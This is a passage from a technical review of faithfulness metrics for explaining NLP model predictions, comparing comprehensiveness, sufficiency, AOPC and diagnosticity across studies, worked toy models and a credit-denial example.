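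Normalized comprehensiveness and F1 without the rationale show no overall agreement, even though both test the effect of removing the same text. They sometimes rank methods in opposite orders by substantial margins. For example, scaled attention beats plain attention by 0.11 on normalized comprehensiveness but loses to it by 0.10 on F1. Smaller differences in F1 could be noise, because the test set has only 334 cases.

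To try to rule out rationale length as an explanation for the results, the study also used ROAR, which removes the same share of tokens for every technique, trains a new classifier on the remaining text and measures how much its performance falls. Attention did best on ROAR, and ISR beat MaRC, contrary to both normalized metrics. Length can't explain why MaRC beat ISR on those metrics, because MaRC's rationales averaged about 519 tokens per case and ISR's about 570.

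The legal expert's judgements are evidence about plausibility, not faithfulness. The expert found that the rationales in seven of ten cases for MaRC and nine of ten for ISR neither supported a violation nor provided enough information to establish one.

### Recent evidence from documents and language models

In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) tested 13 explanation methods on models that process a document's text, layout and image together. They found moderate to strong agreement among several faithfulness and complexity metrics, but concluded that two others, infidelity and monotonicity, are unreliable. These results are closer to ordinary text classification than results from photographs are, but the layout and image inputs could still affect the rankings.

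The best-scoring attribution method can also change between metrics under soft erasure. In that setting, Huang and Chan distinguish attributions that capture compact, sufficient evidence from those that capture broader evidence.

Changing only the unit of measurement seems to matter much less. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) altered the reasoning that language models write before answering and measured the effect on the answer in three ways. For every kind of alteration, each pair of measures had a Pearson correlation of at least 0.67 across individual outputs. The change in probability and the change in log-probability ranked the outputs in nearly the same order, with Spearman correlations of 0.92 to 1.00. All three measures used the same altered reasoning, so these results don't show whether metrics that alter the input differently would agree.

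*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) reports much more disagreement between two metrics for explanations that language models write in ordinary sentences. Each metric classifies an explanation as faithful or unfaithful. For about 310 commonsense questions from the ECQA dataset, the metrics disagreed on 36% to 54% of the explanations, depending on the model.

Part of this disagreement arises because one metric passes more explanations than the other. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the metrics disagreed on 168 explanations, of which 131 passed only the first metric and 37 only the second. The first metric therefore passed 94 more explanations, so the two would have disagreed on at least 94 even if they had ranked the explanations identically. For GPT-4o mini, the split was 95 to 63, so different pass rates account for only 32 of the 158 disagreements. These metrics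 do not score tokens or selected passages, and their disagreement rates can't be used to estimate how often comprehensiveness and sufficiency disagree.

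## Finding why two metrics disagree

When two metrics rank the same explanations in opposite orders, either the comparison is flawed or the metrics measure different things. Differences in settings are the easiest cause to check, because an evaluator can find them by reading the code. Detecting unnatural inputs, or a metric that works in the same way as one of the explanation methods, requires new runs of the model. If the rankings are still reversed after these checks, the metrics probably measure different things, and more careful measurement won't make them agree.

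### Different settings

The simplest mistake is to get a metric's direction wrong, since many papers call reversed sufficiency "sufficiency". After ruling this out, the evaluator should run both metrics with the same output measure, removal grid, removal operation and selection length.

Settings can differ even within a study. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* removes up to five tokens from short contexts but up to 5% of the tokens from long ones, partly to limit the number of model runs. Five tokens are 25% of a 20-token context, so short contexts can lose a much larger share of their tokens. If one attribution method scores better on short contexts and another on long ones, this difference may be the reason.

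Comprehensiveness and sufficiency also erase different amounts of text, even when they use the same grid. On ERASER's grid, they erase the same amount only at 50%. If the metrics agree there and disagree elsewhere, the difference in how much text they erase may explain the disagreement.

### Unnatural inputs

The more text an evaluator removes, the less the input resembles the training data. This difference mattered when Hase and colleagues compared LIME with Anchors on SNLI, in experiments that retrained the model to make damaged text familiar to it. Anchors looks for a few tokens that almost always preserve the prediction.

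| Method | Sufficiency, ordinary models | Sufficiency, retrained models | Comprehensiveness, ordinary models | Comprehensiveness, retrained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.200 | 0.271 | 0.822 | 0.753 |
| Anchors | 0.119 | 0.310 | 0.557 | 0.489 |

For the ordinary models, Anchors was better on sufficiency and LIME on comprehensiveness. After retraining, LIME was better on both.

Across the main results overall, however, familiar inputs changed the scores a great deal but did not make the two metrics agree more often. These results cover eight explanation methods on five datasets, which makes 140 pairs of methods. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness ordered 20 of these pairs differently for the ordinary models and 20 for the retrained ones. Some of these reversals are near-ties. Several methods also search for a separate selection for each metric, so the counts compare methods rather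 than individual explanations.

Evaluators who can't retrain the model can repeat the comparison with a second removal operation. If the ranking of the explanations changes, the result depends on how a particular removal operation affects the model.

### Metrics that resemble an explanation method

Jacovi and Goldberg observe that, without a standard definition of faithfulness, researchers test their methods for whatever properties they believe good explanations should have. These tests are often unique to one paper. Researchers can then build the same idea of importance into both the explanation method and the metric used to evaluate it.

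*Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) argues that this problem affects every erasure metric. An erasure metric that deletes a single word makes the same calculation as occlusion, also called leave-one-out. The paper concludes that erasure metrics are themselves attribution methods, so a good score shows that two attribution methods resemble each other, not that either is faithful.

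To demonstrate this, they explained a BERT sentiment classifier with three methods:

- **Leave-one-out** deletes each word in turn.
- **Marg** replaces a word with likely alternatives and averages the model's predictions over them.
- **HEDGE** scores a span of text by replacing all the other words with padding tokens and measuring how strongly the model still favors its prediction.

They then scored the methods by AOPC and by the area under the probability curve (AUC), modifying 20% of the words in the original tests. The best score in each row is in bold.

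| How the metric changes the text | Score | Leave-one-out | Marg | HEDGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes important words | AOPC, higher is better | **0.541** | 0.477 | 0.466 |
| Deletes important words | AUC, lower is better | **0.526** | 0.588 | 0.638 |
| Replaces important words with likely ones | AOPC, higher is better | 0.378 | **0.391** | 0.324 |
| Replaces important words with likely ones | AUC, lower is better | 0.666 | **0.617** | 0.702 |
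| Pads unimportant words | AOPC, higher is better | 0.935 | 0.928 | **0.978** |
| Pads unimportant words | AUC, higher is better | 0.896 | 0.874 | **0.984** |

Each method won when the metric changed the text the same way the method does. The contrast between leave-one-out and Marg is the cleaner evidence, because both metrics modify the important words and differ only in what replaces them. The padding test uses HEDGE's operation, but it also removes the *unimportant* words, which makes it closer to a sufficiency test. HEDGE may have won because it selects text that supports the prediction by itself, regardless of the filler.

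Some metrics guarantee that a particular method wins. Occlusion always gets a perfect score on the single-deletion correlation, and Zhou and Shah prove that it is also optimal on the share of texts in which deleting the top-ranked word changes the predicted class. It scored highest on that test, with 26.4% against 25.5% for LIME. But when they measured the share of words that had to be deleted before the class changed, occlusion needed 40.6%, far more than LIME. They also point out that anyone can make any method win by defining the metric as closeness to that method's output.

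Klein and colleagues found a similar link in images. Occlusion ranked high on region perturbation but low on pixel flipping and other fine-grained metrics. It covers whole regions, as region perturbation does, which helps to explain these ranks. If the regions are the same size and do not overlap, region perturbation essentially repeats occlusion. But occlusion gives every pixel in a region the same score, so it may deserve its low ranks when the task is to order individual pixels.

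Ju and colleagues conclude that nobody should use erasure metrics to compare attribution methods, because there is no way to establish which modification is the faithful one. This goes further than their evidence, which comes from three methods and one classifier. A method has an advantage when it modifies the input in the same way as the metric, but it does not always score higher. In Zhou and Shah's tests, which delete words, Integrated Gradients had a comprehensiveness of 0.525 and occlusion 0.509, although Integrated Gradients never deletes a word. The metric also removes several words together, which tests combinations that occlusion never tries.

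An evaluator can check for this bias by noting which methods use the same operation as the metric, then repeating the test with an operation that none of the methods uses. If the top-ranked method changes, neither result alone is a good reason to recommend a method.

### A reversal that no rescaling removes

Two metrics can also disagree when nothing has gone wrong. Consider another small model, with one OR pair and one AND pair:

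f = 0.5(x₁ OR x₂) + 0.5(x₃ AND x₄)

With all the features present, the output is 1. With none, it is 0. The table compares two rationales of one feature each.

| Rationale | Output on it alone | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Output without it | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| x₃ | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Sufficiency favors x₁ and comprehensiveness favors x₃ because x₁ is redundant with x₂, while x₃ depends on x₄. Removing x₁ has no effect because x₂ can take its place, but x₁ alone produces half the output. Removing x₃ disables the AND pair, but x₃ contributes nothing without x₄. In a film review, "superb" and "moving" can be redundant, while "not" and "boring" depend on each other.

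None of the earlier causes applies here. The rationales have the same length, the removal operation is exact, the formula defines the output for every combination of features, and no attribution method is involved. The null difference is 1 for both rationales, so dividing by it changes nothing.

Choosing another length doesn't resolve the disagreement either. All six rationales with two features score 0.5 on both metrics. With three features, the metrics again rank two rationales in opposite order. {x₁, x₃, x₄} has a sufficiency of 0 and a comprehensiveness of 0.5, while {x₁, x₂, x₃} has a sufficiency of 0.5 and a comprehensiveness of 1.

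Normalized AOPC makes the conflict as large as it can be:

| Ranking, most important first | Comprehensiveness, AOPC | Comprehensiveness, NAOPC | Sufficiency, AOPC | Sufficiency, NAOPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₃, x₄, x₂ | 0.50 | 0 (worst) | 0.50 | 0 (best) |
| x₃, x₁, x₂, x₄ | 0.75 | 1 (best) | 0.75 | 1 (worst) |

The ranking with the best possible sufficiency has the worst possible comprehensiveness, and vice versa. Rescaling each metric can't remove this disagreement, because it doesn't change how the metric orders explanations of the same output.

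This kind of reversal cannot happen in a linear model, where every feature adds a fixed amount to the output. A rationale's comprehensiveness is then the sum of its features' contributions, and its sufficiency is the null difference minus that sum, so any change to the rationale that improves one score improves the other by the same amount. A reversal between two rationales on the same input therefore proves that some features interact, at least under the removal operation used.

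Jacovi and Goldberg say that erasure tests assume features contribute independently, though they do not necessarily endorse this assumption. Edin and colleagues show that the assumption can make a metric impossible to satisfy. They describe sensitivity-n as requiring the removed features' attribution scores to add up to the resulting change in the output. For the model x₁ OR x₂, removing both features lowers the output by 1, so the scores must add up to 1. Removing either feature alone has no effect, so each score must also be 0, and no attribution can meet both requirements.

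An evaluator can test a pair of words for interaction by deleting each word separately and then both together:

- If the joint drop is larger than the sum of the separate drops, the words are redundant. For x₁ and x₂, the separate drops are 0 and the joint drop is 0.5.
- If the joint drop is smaller than the sum, the words depend on each other. For x₃ and x₄, the separate drops are 0.5 each, and the joint drop is also 0.5.

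### Three choices behind every metric

Shanklin and colleagues offer a general account of why such reversals occur. They describe a metric as a combination of three choices:

1. **Comparisons:** which altered inputs to compare with the original.
2. **Assessment:** how to judge the model's response to each altered input.
3. **Aggregation:** how to combine the judgements into one score.

In symbols, the faithfulness of an explanation e on an input x is

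Faith(e; x, s) = 𝒜 [ℓ(ω; s)], with the comparisons ω drawn from ν

Here s is the model's score for the output being explained, such as the probability of the predicted class. The comparisons come from the distribution ν, ℓ assesses each one, and 𝒜 aggregates the results, usually by averaging. For comprehensiveness, the only comparison is with the text without the rationale, and ℓ is the drop in probability. AOPC uses the same ℓ but more comparisons.

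They rewrite eight existing metrics in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. The metrics fall into three families:

| Family | What a good explanation should do | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | Its attribution values predict or track changes in the output | Infidelity, faithfulness correlation |
| Dependence | Disturbing the features it identifies changes the output | Comprehensiveness, AOPC, PGI |
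| Retained support and invariance | The features it identifies preserve the output, or disturbing the others leaves it unchanged | Sufficiency, insertion AUC, PGU |

Faithfulness correlation compares the summed attributions of random groups of features with the effects of removing those groups. Insertion AUC tracks the model's output as features are added back in order of importance. PGI measures how much the prediction changes when the top-ranked features are perturbed, and PGU does the same for the remaining features.

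Infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness are rank-non-equivalent, meaning that any two of them can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. The proof uses one model with four features and an output of 20 on the full input. Sufficiency is computed by keeping only each attribution's top two features, and comprehensiveness by removing them.

| Attribution | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
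|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1, 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2, 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3, 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each attribution scores best on a different metric. The first has a perfect infidelity score because its values equal the drops from removing the features one at a time. Yet keeping only its top two features preserves the least output, and removing them causes the smallest drop. Adding a feature never lowers this model's output, so these reversals don't depend on evidence against the prediction.

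Shanklin and colleagues then ask whether the disagreement arises because researchers have rival ideas of what faithfulness means, make the same general idea precise in different ways, or measure the same quantity with different errors. They argue mainly for the second. Faithfulness requires an explanation to be accurate, but accuracy can only be judged against a definite claim, and a rationale alone doesn't show whether that claim is about dependence or sufficiency. They therefore call faithfulness incompletely specified, and conclude that the missing claim has to come from how the explanation is used.

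The four-feature OR/AND model supports this argument, since two users with different goals don't need each other's metrics. Someone who wants to know what to delete to change the output should choose x₃, and someone who wants a single feature that supports the output by itself should choose x₁.

### A credit denial

Shanklin and colleagues take their test case from US law. A lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant the "principal reasons", which must accurately describe the factors the lender considered. The rules don't prescribe a method for selecting the reasons. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed one based on Shapley values. It compares the applicant with an approved reference profile and divides the difference in their scores among factors such as credit history. A factor's share is its average effect on the score over all the orders in which the factors could switch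 from the reference values to the applicant's. The lender then reports the factors with the largest shares to the applicant.

Shanklin and colleagues show that, when the number of reasons is fixed, this procedure ranks notices exactly as a variant of faithfulness correlation does. They then consider whether the purpose of the notice justifies the choices behind that metric, and reach different answers for two of those choices.

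A reference profile close to the approval threshold is fairly clearly better than that of an exceptionally good applicant. The notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, and one of its purposes is to show applicants where they fell short. One of the example methods in the official guidance also compares applicants with people at or slightly above the passing score. The bank's procedure allows such a reference, but its published illustration uses a favorable profile at the 75th percentile of each factor.

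How to treat interactions remains an open question. In one example, a short credit history and high utilization (using much of the available credit) together add 4 to the applicant's log-odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. Delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, independently of the other factors. Shapley values split the joint effect equally, giving history and utilization 2 each, so a notice listing the top two reasons names delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting utilization alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either named factor. If the lender's utilization figure were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

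Applying the two erasure scores to the same example, with the reference profile's values in place of the removed factors, produces another reversal:

| Reasons in the notice | Mean Shapley share | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delinquency, inquiries | **2.75** | 5.5 | **4.0** |
| Delinquency, utilization | 2.50 | **7.0** | 6.5 |
| History, utilization | 2.00 | 4.0 | 5.5 |

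Sufficiency supports the bank's notice. Comprehensiveness favors naming delinquency and utilization, because correcting both would lower the score most.

Shanklin and colleagues do not conclude that notices should rank factors by their individual effects. If either of two bad factors is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so individual effects credit neither. They leave it to defenders of the Shapley ranking to explain why shares of responsibility should decide what a notice discloses, and they leave the choices of assessment and aggregation for future work. The case supports part of their claim that how a metric will be used can determine which one to choose, but it shows that even a detailed legal setting can leave an important choice undecided.

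### How much disagreement is measurement error?

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the metrics differ in what they define, not in how well they calculate it, because the paper's formulas reproduce each metric exactly. The rival view is that many metrics measure the same property with different errors. If so, better perturbations and more validation should bring their rankings closer together.

This reply is not decisive. Two badly designed thermometers also calculate different quantities, each of which could be given an exact formula, but both are still meant to measure temperature. The framework also admits only metrics that use the model's outputs on the original and altered inputs, which excludes any test of whether the model's internal computation used the selected words. Some of the agreement on what counts as accuracy therefore comes from the choice of metrics. The authors acknowledge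 that certain choices, such as what replaces removed features, could be either a matter of definition or a source of error, depending on the setting.

There is good evidence that some metrics are unreliable. In the document-model experiments of Saifullah and colleagues, infidelity and monotonicity did not correlate with any other faithfulness metric, and they showed no statistically significant differences between the explanation methods. A metric that measured a different but real property should still show consistent differences between methods, so the lack of correlation is more likely due to error. Sensitivity-n, by contrast, had correlations of around 0.5 to 0.65 with other metrics.

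Zhou and Shah found an even clearer failure in one of their metrics, which adds words to an empty text, least important first, and tests how steadily the model's output rises. Random rankings scored highest, at 0.599, and LIME scored lowest, at 0.342. This is probably because a good ranking adds the useless words first, so the output barely moves until the end, whereas a random order raises it gradually. Zhou and Shah call this a fundamental flaw in the metric.

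The three families help to distinguish error from a real difference in what the metrics test. Two versions of comprehensiveness, one that deletes words and one that masks them, are usually meant to test the same claim. If they rank explanations differently, the evaluator should suspect the removal operation. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency test different claims, so there is no reason to expect them to agree, and forcing them to agree could hide a real interaction between words. The evidence for a real difference is strongest when the metrics still rank the explanations differently under a second removal operation and the joint-deletion test shows redundancy or dependence among the words.

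Sometimes the explanation itself is too simple. Jacovi and Goldberg note that every explanation approximates the model and loses information, which is why they want to grade faithfulness by degree instead of treating it as all or nothing. In the OR/AND model, neither x₁ nor x₃ alone explains the output well. Either of the first two features is enough for half the output, and both of the last two are needed for the other half. A list of important features cannot express this, whichever metric the evaluator uses to choose it.

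## Testing whether a metric recognises a faithful explanation

If two metrics test the same claim but rank explanations differently, an evaluator needs to know which one to trust. The evaluator can check them on explanations whose faithfulness is already known, but these are hard to find because nobody knows exactly what a neural network's output depends on.

Chan and colleagues give an example of the problem. They used four attribution methods to explain how a small neural network classified the film-review sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". They then ranked the attributions by sufficiency and by a decision-flip metric, which measures the share of tokens that an evaluator must delete, most important first, before the predicted class changes.

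| Attribution | Rank on sufficiency | Rank on share of tokens to flip |
|---|---|---|
| Word omission | 1 | 4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2 | 2 |
| Saliency map | 3 | 3 |
| LIME | 4 | 1 |

LIME is the worst explanation on one metric and the best on the other, and the metrics order five of the six pairs differently.

### Diagnosticity

Chan and colleagues propose to judge metrics by their diagnosticity, the probability that a metric prefers the more faithful of two explanations. If u ≻ v means that u is more faithful than v, and u ≻_F v means that metric F scores u as more faithful, then

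D(F) = P(u ≻_F v | u ≻ v)

Estimating this probability requires pairs in which u is more faithful than v. Chan and colleagues take u from an attribution method and make v by giving every token a random score between 0 and 1. Unlike random scores, an attribution method uses information about the model, so u is very likely to be more faithful.

They allow for a small probability ε that a pair is the wrong way round. Let q be the probability that the metric prefers u in such a pair. The measured diagnosticity is then

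(1 − ε) × D + ε × q = D + ε × (q − D)

Because q and D both lie between 0 and 1, the measured value differs from the true one by at most ε. The estimate is good if ε is small, but the experiment doesn't measure ε.

### Six metrics on two small models

The experiments used two film-review datasets, SST and IMDB, and the news dataset AG. Chan and colleagues trained BERT and a CNN, a simpler neural network with a single convolutional layer, on each dataset. For every combination of dataset and model, they drew 8,000 random pairs of a text and an attribution method. The methods were LIME, word omission (another name for occlusion), and two versions each of saliency maps and Integrated Gradients.

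They compared comprehensiveness and sufficiency, averaged over ERASER's five thresholds, with four other metrics:

- **Top-token flip** is 1 if deleting the highest-scoring token changes the predicted class, and 0 otherwise.
- **Share of tokens to flip** is the decision-flip metric from the example. It is 1 if the class never changes, and lower values are better.
- **Removal correlation** compares each token's score with the model's probability after that token is removed, and is high if removing high-scoring tokens leaves a low probability.
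- **Monotonicity** adds tokens to an empty text, least important first, and correlates their scores with the probability after each addition.

The table gives averages over the three datasets. The number of model runs excludes the run on the full text.

| Metric | Diagnosticity, BERT | Diagnosticity, CNN | Model runs per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5.0 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5.0 |
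| Monotonicity | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87.1 |
| Share of tokens to flip | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39.4 |
| Removal correlation | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87.1 |
| Top-token flip | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1.0 |

Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency because both have high diagnosticity and require few model runs. The difference in the number of runs grows with text length. On IMDB, the two correlation metrics required an average of 193 runs per text, while comprehensiveness and sufficiency still required five.

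The main reason to prefer these two metrics over monotonicity is that they take less computation. On the CNN, the average diagnosticities of the three metrics are within 0.7 percentage points of each other, and each average has a sampling error of about 0.3 points. Monotonicity also had the highest diagnosticity on SST for both models. These are 2022 results for two small classifiers, and they don't show how the metrics would compare on a current large language model.

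Monotonicity's good result is surprising, because Zhou and Shah found that random rankings beat every real attribution on a similar metric. The results may differ because Zhou and Shah's version requires the probability to rise steadily, which good rankings don't produce, while Chan and colleagues correlate the probability with the scores themselves. If a good attribution gives high scores to only a few tokens, the scores and the probability both jump at the end.

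### Why the flip test scores 8%

The top-token flip test has a diagnosticity of 8.1%, below the 50% expected from random guessing, mostly because the formula counts ties as failures. Deleting one token rarely changes the predicted class, so the faithful and random explanations usually both score 0. The low figure does not mean that the random explanation nearly always scores higher.

Suppose the top token of a real attribution flips the class in 10% of texts and a random token does so in 2%. If these events are independent, the results are:

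| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Metric prefers the real attribution | 9.8% |
| Metric prefers the random scores | 1.8% |
| Tie | 88.4% |

The diagnosticity is 9.8%, although the metric correctly ranks 84% of the pairs that are not tied. Counting each tie as half a success would raise the diagnosticity to 54%. The test is a poor way to judge a single explanation, but it can still separate methods over a large dataset. Reporting the number of ties makes a published diagnosticity much easier to interpret.

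Flip tests also depend on the model's default class. If the model already predicts that class, deleting words is unlikely to change the prediction, however good the explanation is.

### What beating random scores can show

The test assumes that real attributions are more faithful than random scores, which may be false often enough to matter. A perfect metric would have D = 1 and q = 0, so its measured diagnosticity would be 1 − ε. If the random scores were more faithful in a quarter of the pairs (ε = 0.25), a perfect metric would score 75%, about the same as comprehensiveness did. We therefore can't tell from the published figure whether comprehensiveness is a mediocre metric or a good one tested on some pairs where the assumption fails.

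A metric can also score 100% without measuring faithfulness. Random scores between 0 and 1 are spread evenly, while many attribution methods concentrate their scores on a few tokens. A metric that ranked more concentrated scores higher would rank the real attribution above the random one nearly every time, without running the model. It would do so even when the real attribution was wrong, and so would score higher than a perfect metric.

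The choice of methods guarantees removal correlation some successes. Its printed formula deletes each token separately, so word omission always gets a perfect score, which random scores almost never match. If the code follows the formula, about a sixth of the pairs are automatic successes. On BERT, the metric's diagnosticity would then be about 60% for the other five methods, compared with 66.9% for all six.

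Even with perfect pairs, the test would be too easy, because people most often use these metrics to choose between two reasonable methods. A metric may reliably separate LIME from random scores but do no better than chance at separating LIME from Integrated Gradients.

*F-Fidelity* (2024) describes a harder test that adds increasing amounts of noise to an explanation and checks whether the metric ranks the results from least to most noisy. In a case study on one image, an ordinary removal metric and ROAR each failed, at some settings, to separate the two lowest noise levels. The test can therefore reveal when a metric detects only large errors. However, it assumes that the original explanation is faithful, since adding noise to an unfaithful one won't necessarily make it worse.

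All these tests also require someone to decide which explanation is more faithful. Shanklin and colleagues point out that showing how reliably a metric measures a requirement doesn't establish that the requirement is the right one. In the earlier OR/AND model, x₁ scored better on sufficiency and x₃ on comprehensiveness. Neither metric should get a lower diagnosticity score for disagreeing with the other about that pair.

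### Soft metrics

In *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, Zhao and Aletras used diagnosticity to compare ordinary erasure with soft erasure, which removes part of each token's embedding according to its score. They tested five attribution methods on four datasets with BERT and two related models. They used every combination of text and method instead of sampling pairs.

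| Metric | Ordinary erasure | Soft erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Normalized comprehensiveness | 0.394 | 0.529 |
| Normalized sufficiency | 0.349 | 0.462 |

Soft erasure did better in 16 of 18 comparisons, but only soft comprehensiveness averaged above 0.50. The ordinary metrics did far worse than in the 2022 study, even though both studies used the same five thresholds. Part of the reason may be that Zhao and Aletras clip negative drops to zero, which creates ties, while Chan and colleagues keep the negative values. The attribution methods also differ, and Zhao and Aletras did not include LIME or word omission.

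The soft metrics' advantage may come from differences in average attribution score rather than from better recognition of faithful explanations. Huang and Chan showed that soft scores depend on this average. Random scores average 0.5, so a method whose scores average 0.8 has an advantage over them on both metrics even if its ranking is no better, and a method with low scores has a disadvantage. Repeating the comparison while retaining the same share of the input for every method would show how much of the improvement remains.

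### Models that people can read

Another approach is to use a model simple enough that the correct explanation of its predictions is known. Chan and colleagues suggested linear regression for future work. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, used decision trees, which reach a prediction through a series of yes/no tests on individual features. They trained one tree on images of simple shapes with black backgrounds and another on images of the same kinds of shapes with textured backgrounds. The explanation of a prediction consisted of the pixels the tree tested to reach it.

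Miró-Nicolau and colleagues tested four metrics, including region-based AOPC and infidelity, and none gave these explanations a perfect score. The best score was 30% away from the expected value, and they conclude that current metrics are not reliable enough for real use.

This conclusion depends on whether the explanations were perfect. The path through the tree shows which pixels the model tested, but the scores came from the impurity criterion, which measures how well a test separated the *training* examples. A pixel can therefore have a high score even if changing it would barely affect the prediction for the image being explained. A metric that measures changes in the output would then correctly give the explanation a low score. Linear models avoid this problem because each feature's contribution is exact, but they can't be used to test how a metric handles interactions between features.

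### A model with nothing to explain

Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, tested sufficiency and comprehensiveness on models that had learned nothing. They trained BERT and ModernBERT on random sequences of 20 tokens, such as punctuation marks, with random labels, and the models performed at chance level.

Attribution methods still had strong position biases, meaning that their top-ranked token was unusually often in certain positions. The plain gradient method had the strongest bias of the six methods on most of these datasets. Kamp and colleagues expected it to be relatively unfaithful, since no position carried any information about the label. But when they tested the top token of each attribution on the punctuation dataset, the gradient method did not stand out on either metric. Average sufficiency was between −0.07 and 0.00 and average comprehensiveness between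 0.00 and 0.01 for every method.

They conclude that the metrics can't detect biased attributions when a model has failed to learn its task. However, if no token affects the output, no ranking of the tokens is more faithful than another, and equal scores are the right result. Sufficiency can mislead when read alone, because a score near 0 normally means an excellent explanation. Near-zero comprehensiveness on the same texts is a warning, and a null difference close to zero would confirm that there was little to explain. Kamp and colleagues suggest using such scores to check the model instead of the explanation.

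### Edited language models

Random scores have no obvious equivalent for explanations written in sentences, because random words aren't an explanation. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) create pairs of faithful and unfaithful explanations by changing what a language model treats as true. One version of the model receives the false information that Rihanna is a researcher, and another that she is a lawyer. Both should answer "No" when asked whether Rihanna is a singer, but for different reasons. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher" is therefore faithful to the first version and unfaithful to the second. Causal diagnosticity is the share of such pairs in which a metric gives the faithful explanation the better score.

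They used two models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and four tasks: checking facts, completing analogies, counting objects and answering questions that need several steps of reasoning. In the main tests, they put the false information in the prompt and used explanations written to match it. The table gives the range over the eight combinations of task and model for five metrics that test reasoning written before the answer.

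| Metric | What it does | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Answering | Cuts the reasoning short | 0.286 | 0.752 |
| Filler Tokens | Replaces the reasoning with dots | 0.266 | 0.824 |
| Adding Mistakes | Inserts an error into the reasoning | 0.405 | 0.599 |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords the reasoning | 0.509 | 0.609 |
| CC-SHAP | Compares the input tokens behind the answer with those behind the explanation | 0.318 | 0.939 |

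Paraphrasing was the most consistent, but it was significantly above 0.50 in only five of the eight tests. No metric was significantly above 0.50 on the multi-step questions. Results did not generally improve with model size in tests of Qwen models with up to 72 billion parameters.

Ties had a large effect here too. Filler Tokens scored 0.008 on Qwen's fact-checking task when it recorded only whether the answer changed, and 0.824 when it recorded the change in the model's score for the answer. Two other metrics with yes/no results never scored above 0.08.

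The edits were not always successful. Zaman and Srivastava checked them by testing whether the model assigned a higher probability to the supposedly faithful explanation than to the other one. It nearly always did in fact-checking, but in fewer than half of the analogy pairs. CC-SHAP's extreme scores, 0.318 and 0.939, both come from the analogy task, so they are weak evidence about the metric. On the other three tasks, it scored between 0.490 and 0.598.

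The editing method also affects the scores. When Zaman and Srivastava changed Qwen's parameters instead of its prompt, the score for Filler Tokens fell from 0.824 to 0.459 on fact-checking. They report correlations of at least 0.90 between the metrics' scores under the two editing methods, but the metrics that score near zero under both would produce a high correlation even if the others ranked differently.

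Early Answering and Filler Tokens resemble comprehensiveness in that they erase text and measure the effect on the answer, but they erase the model's written reasoning rather than the evidence in its input. These results are therefore a reason to test erasure metrics on language models, but they cannot be used to estimate how well comprehensiveness or sufficiency would perform on selected passages.

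### Planted shortcuts

For attributions and rationales, an evaluator can plant the evidence in the training data. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, did this with BERT and an LSTM on two film-review datasets and a dataset of toxic comments:

1. Choose a rule, such as "a text containing the token #0 belongs to class 0, and a text containing #1 belongs to class 1".
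2. Copy some of the training texts, insert the tokens and set the labels according to the rule. The new texts made each dataset 20% larger.
3. Train one model on the enlarged dataset and another on the original.
4. Test both models on new texts that all follow the rule. The first model should be almost always right and the second should be at chance level.
5. Check whether each attribution method ranks the planted tokens at the top.

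The models trained on planted data were at least 99.7% accurate in step 4, and the others scored 50%. This is good evidence that the first models used the planted tokens. Besides the single-token rule, Bastings and colleagues tested a rule in which #0 or #1 counts only if a third token is present, and one in which the order of #0 and #1 determines the class.

The table shows the share of planted tokens that each of four methods ranked at the top on SST2. The gradient method uses the size of each token's gradient.

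| Method | BERT, single token | BERT, token in context | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, single token | LSTM, token in context | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| InputXGrad | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |

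InputXGrad scored perfectly on the single-token rule with the LSTM, but with BERT it missed the token in most texts. Averaging the components of BERT's gradient instead of taking its norm lowered the single-token result from 0.99 to 0.43.

That averaged gradient is one of the six methods that Chan and colleagues assumed to be more faithful than random scores. It missed the planted token in 57% of texts. If its ranking of the token in those texts was no better than chance, random scores would rank the token higher in nearly 30% of all texts. An ε of that size would far exceed the differences between the leading metrics.

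Bastings and colleagues used data with planted tokens to test attribution methods, but the same data can also test metrics. For each text, the evaluator pairs an attribution that ranks the planted tokens at the top with one that misses them, then checks which one the metric rates as more faithful. This is harder than telling an attribution from random scores, because both attributions come from real methods. The evaluator also knows the right answer without relying on another erasure metric.

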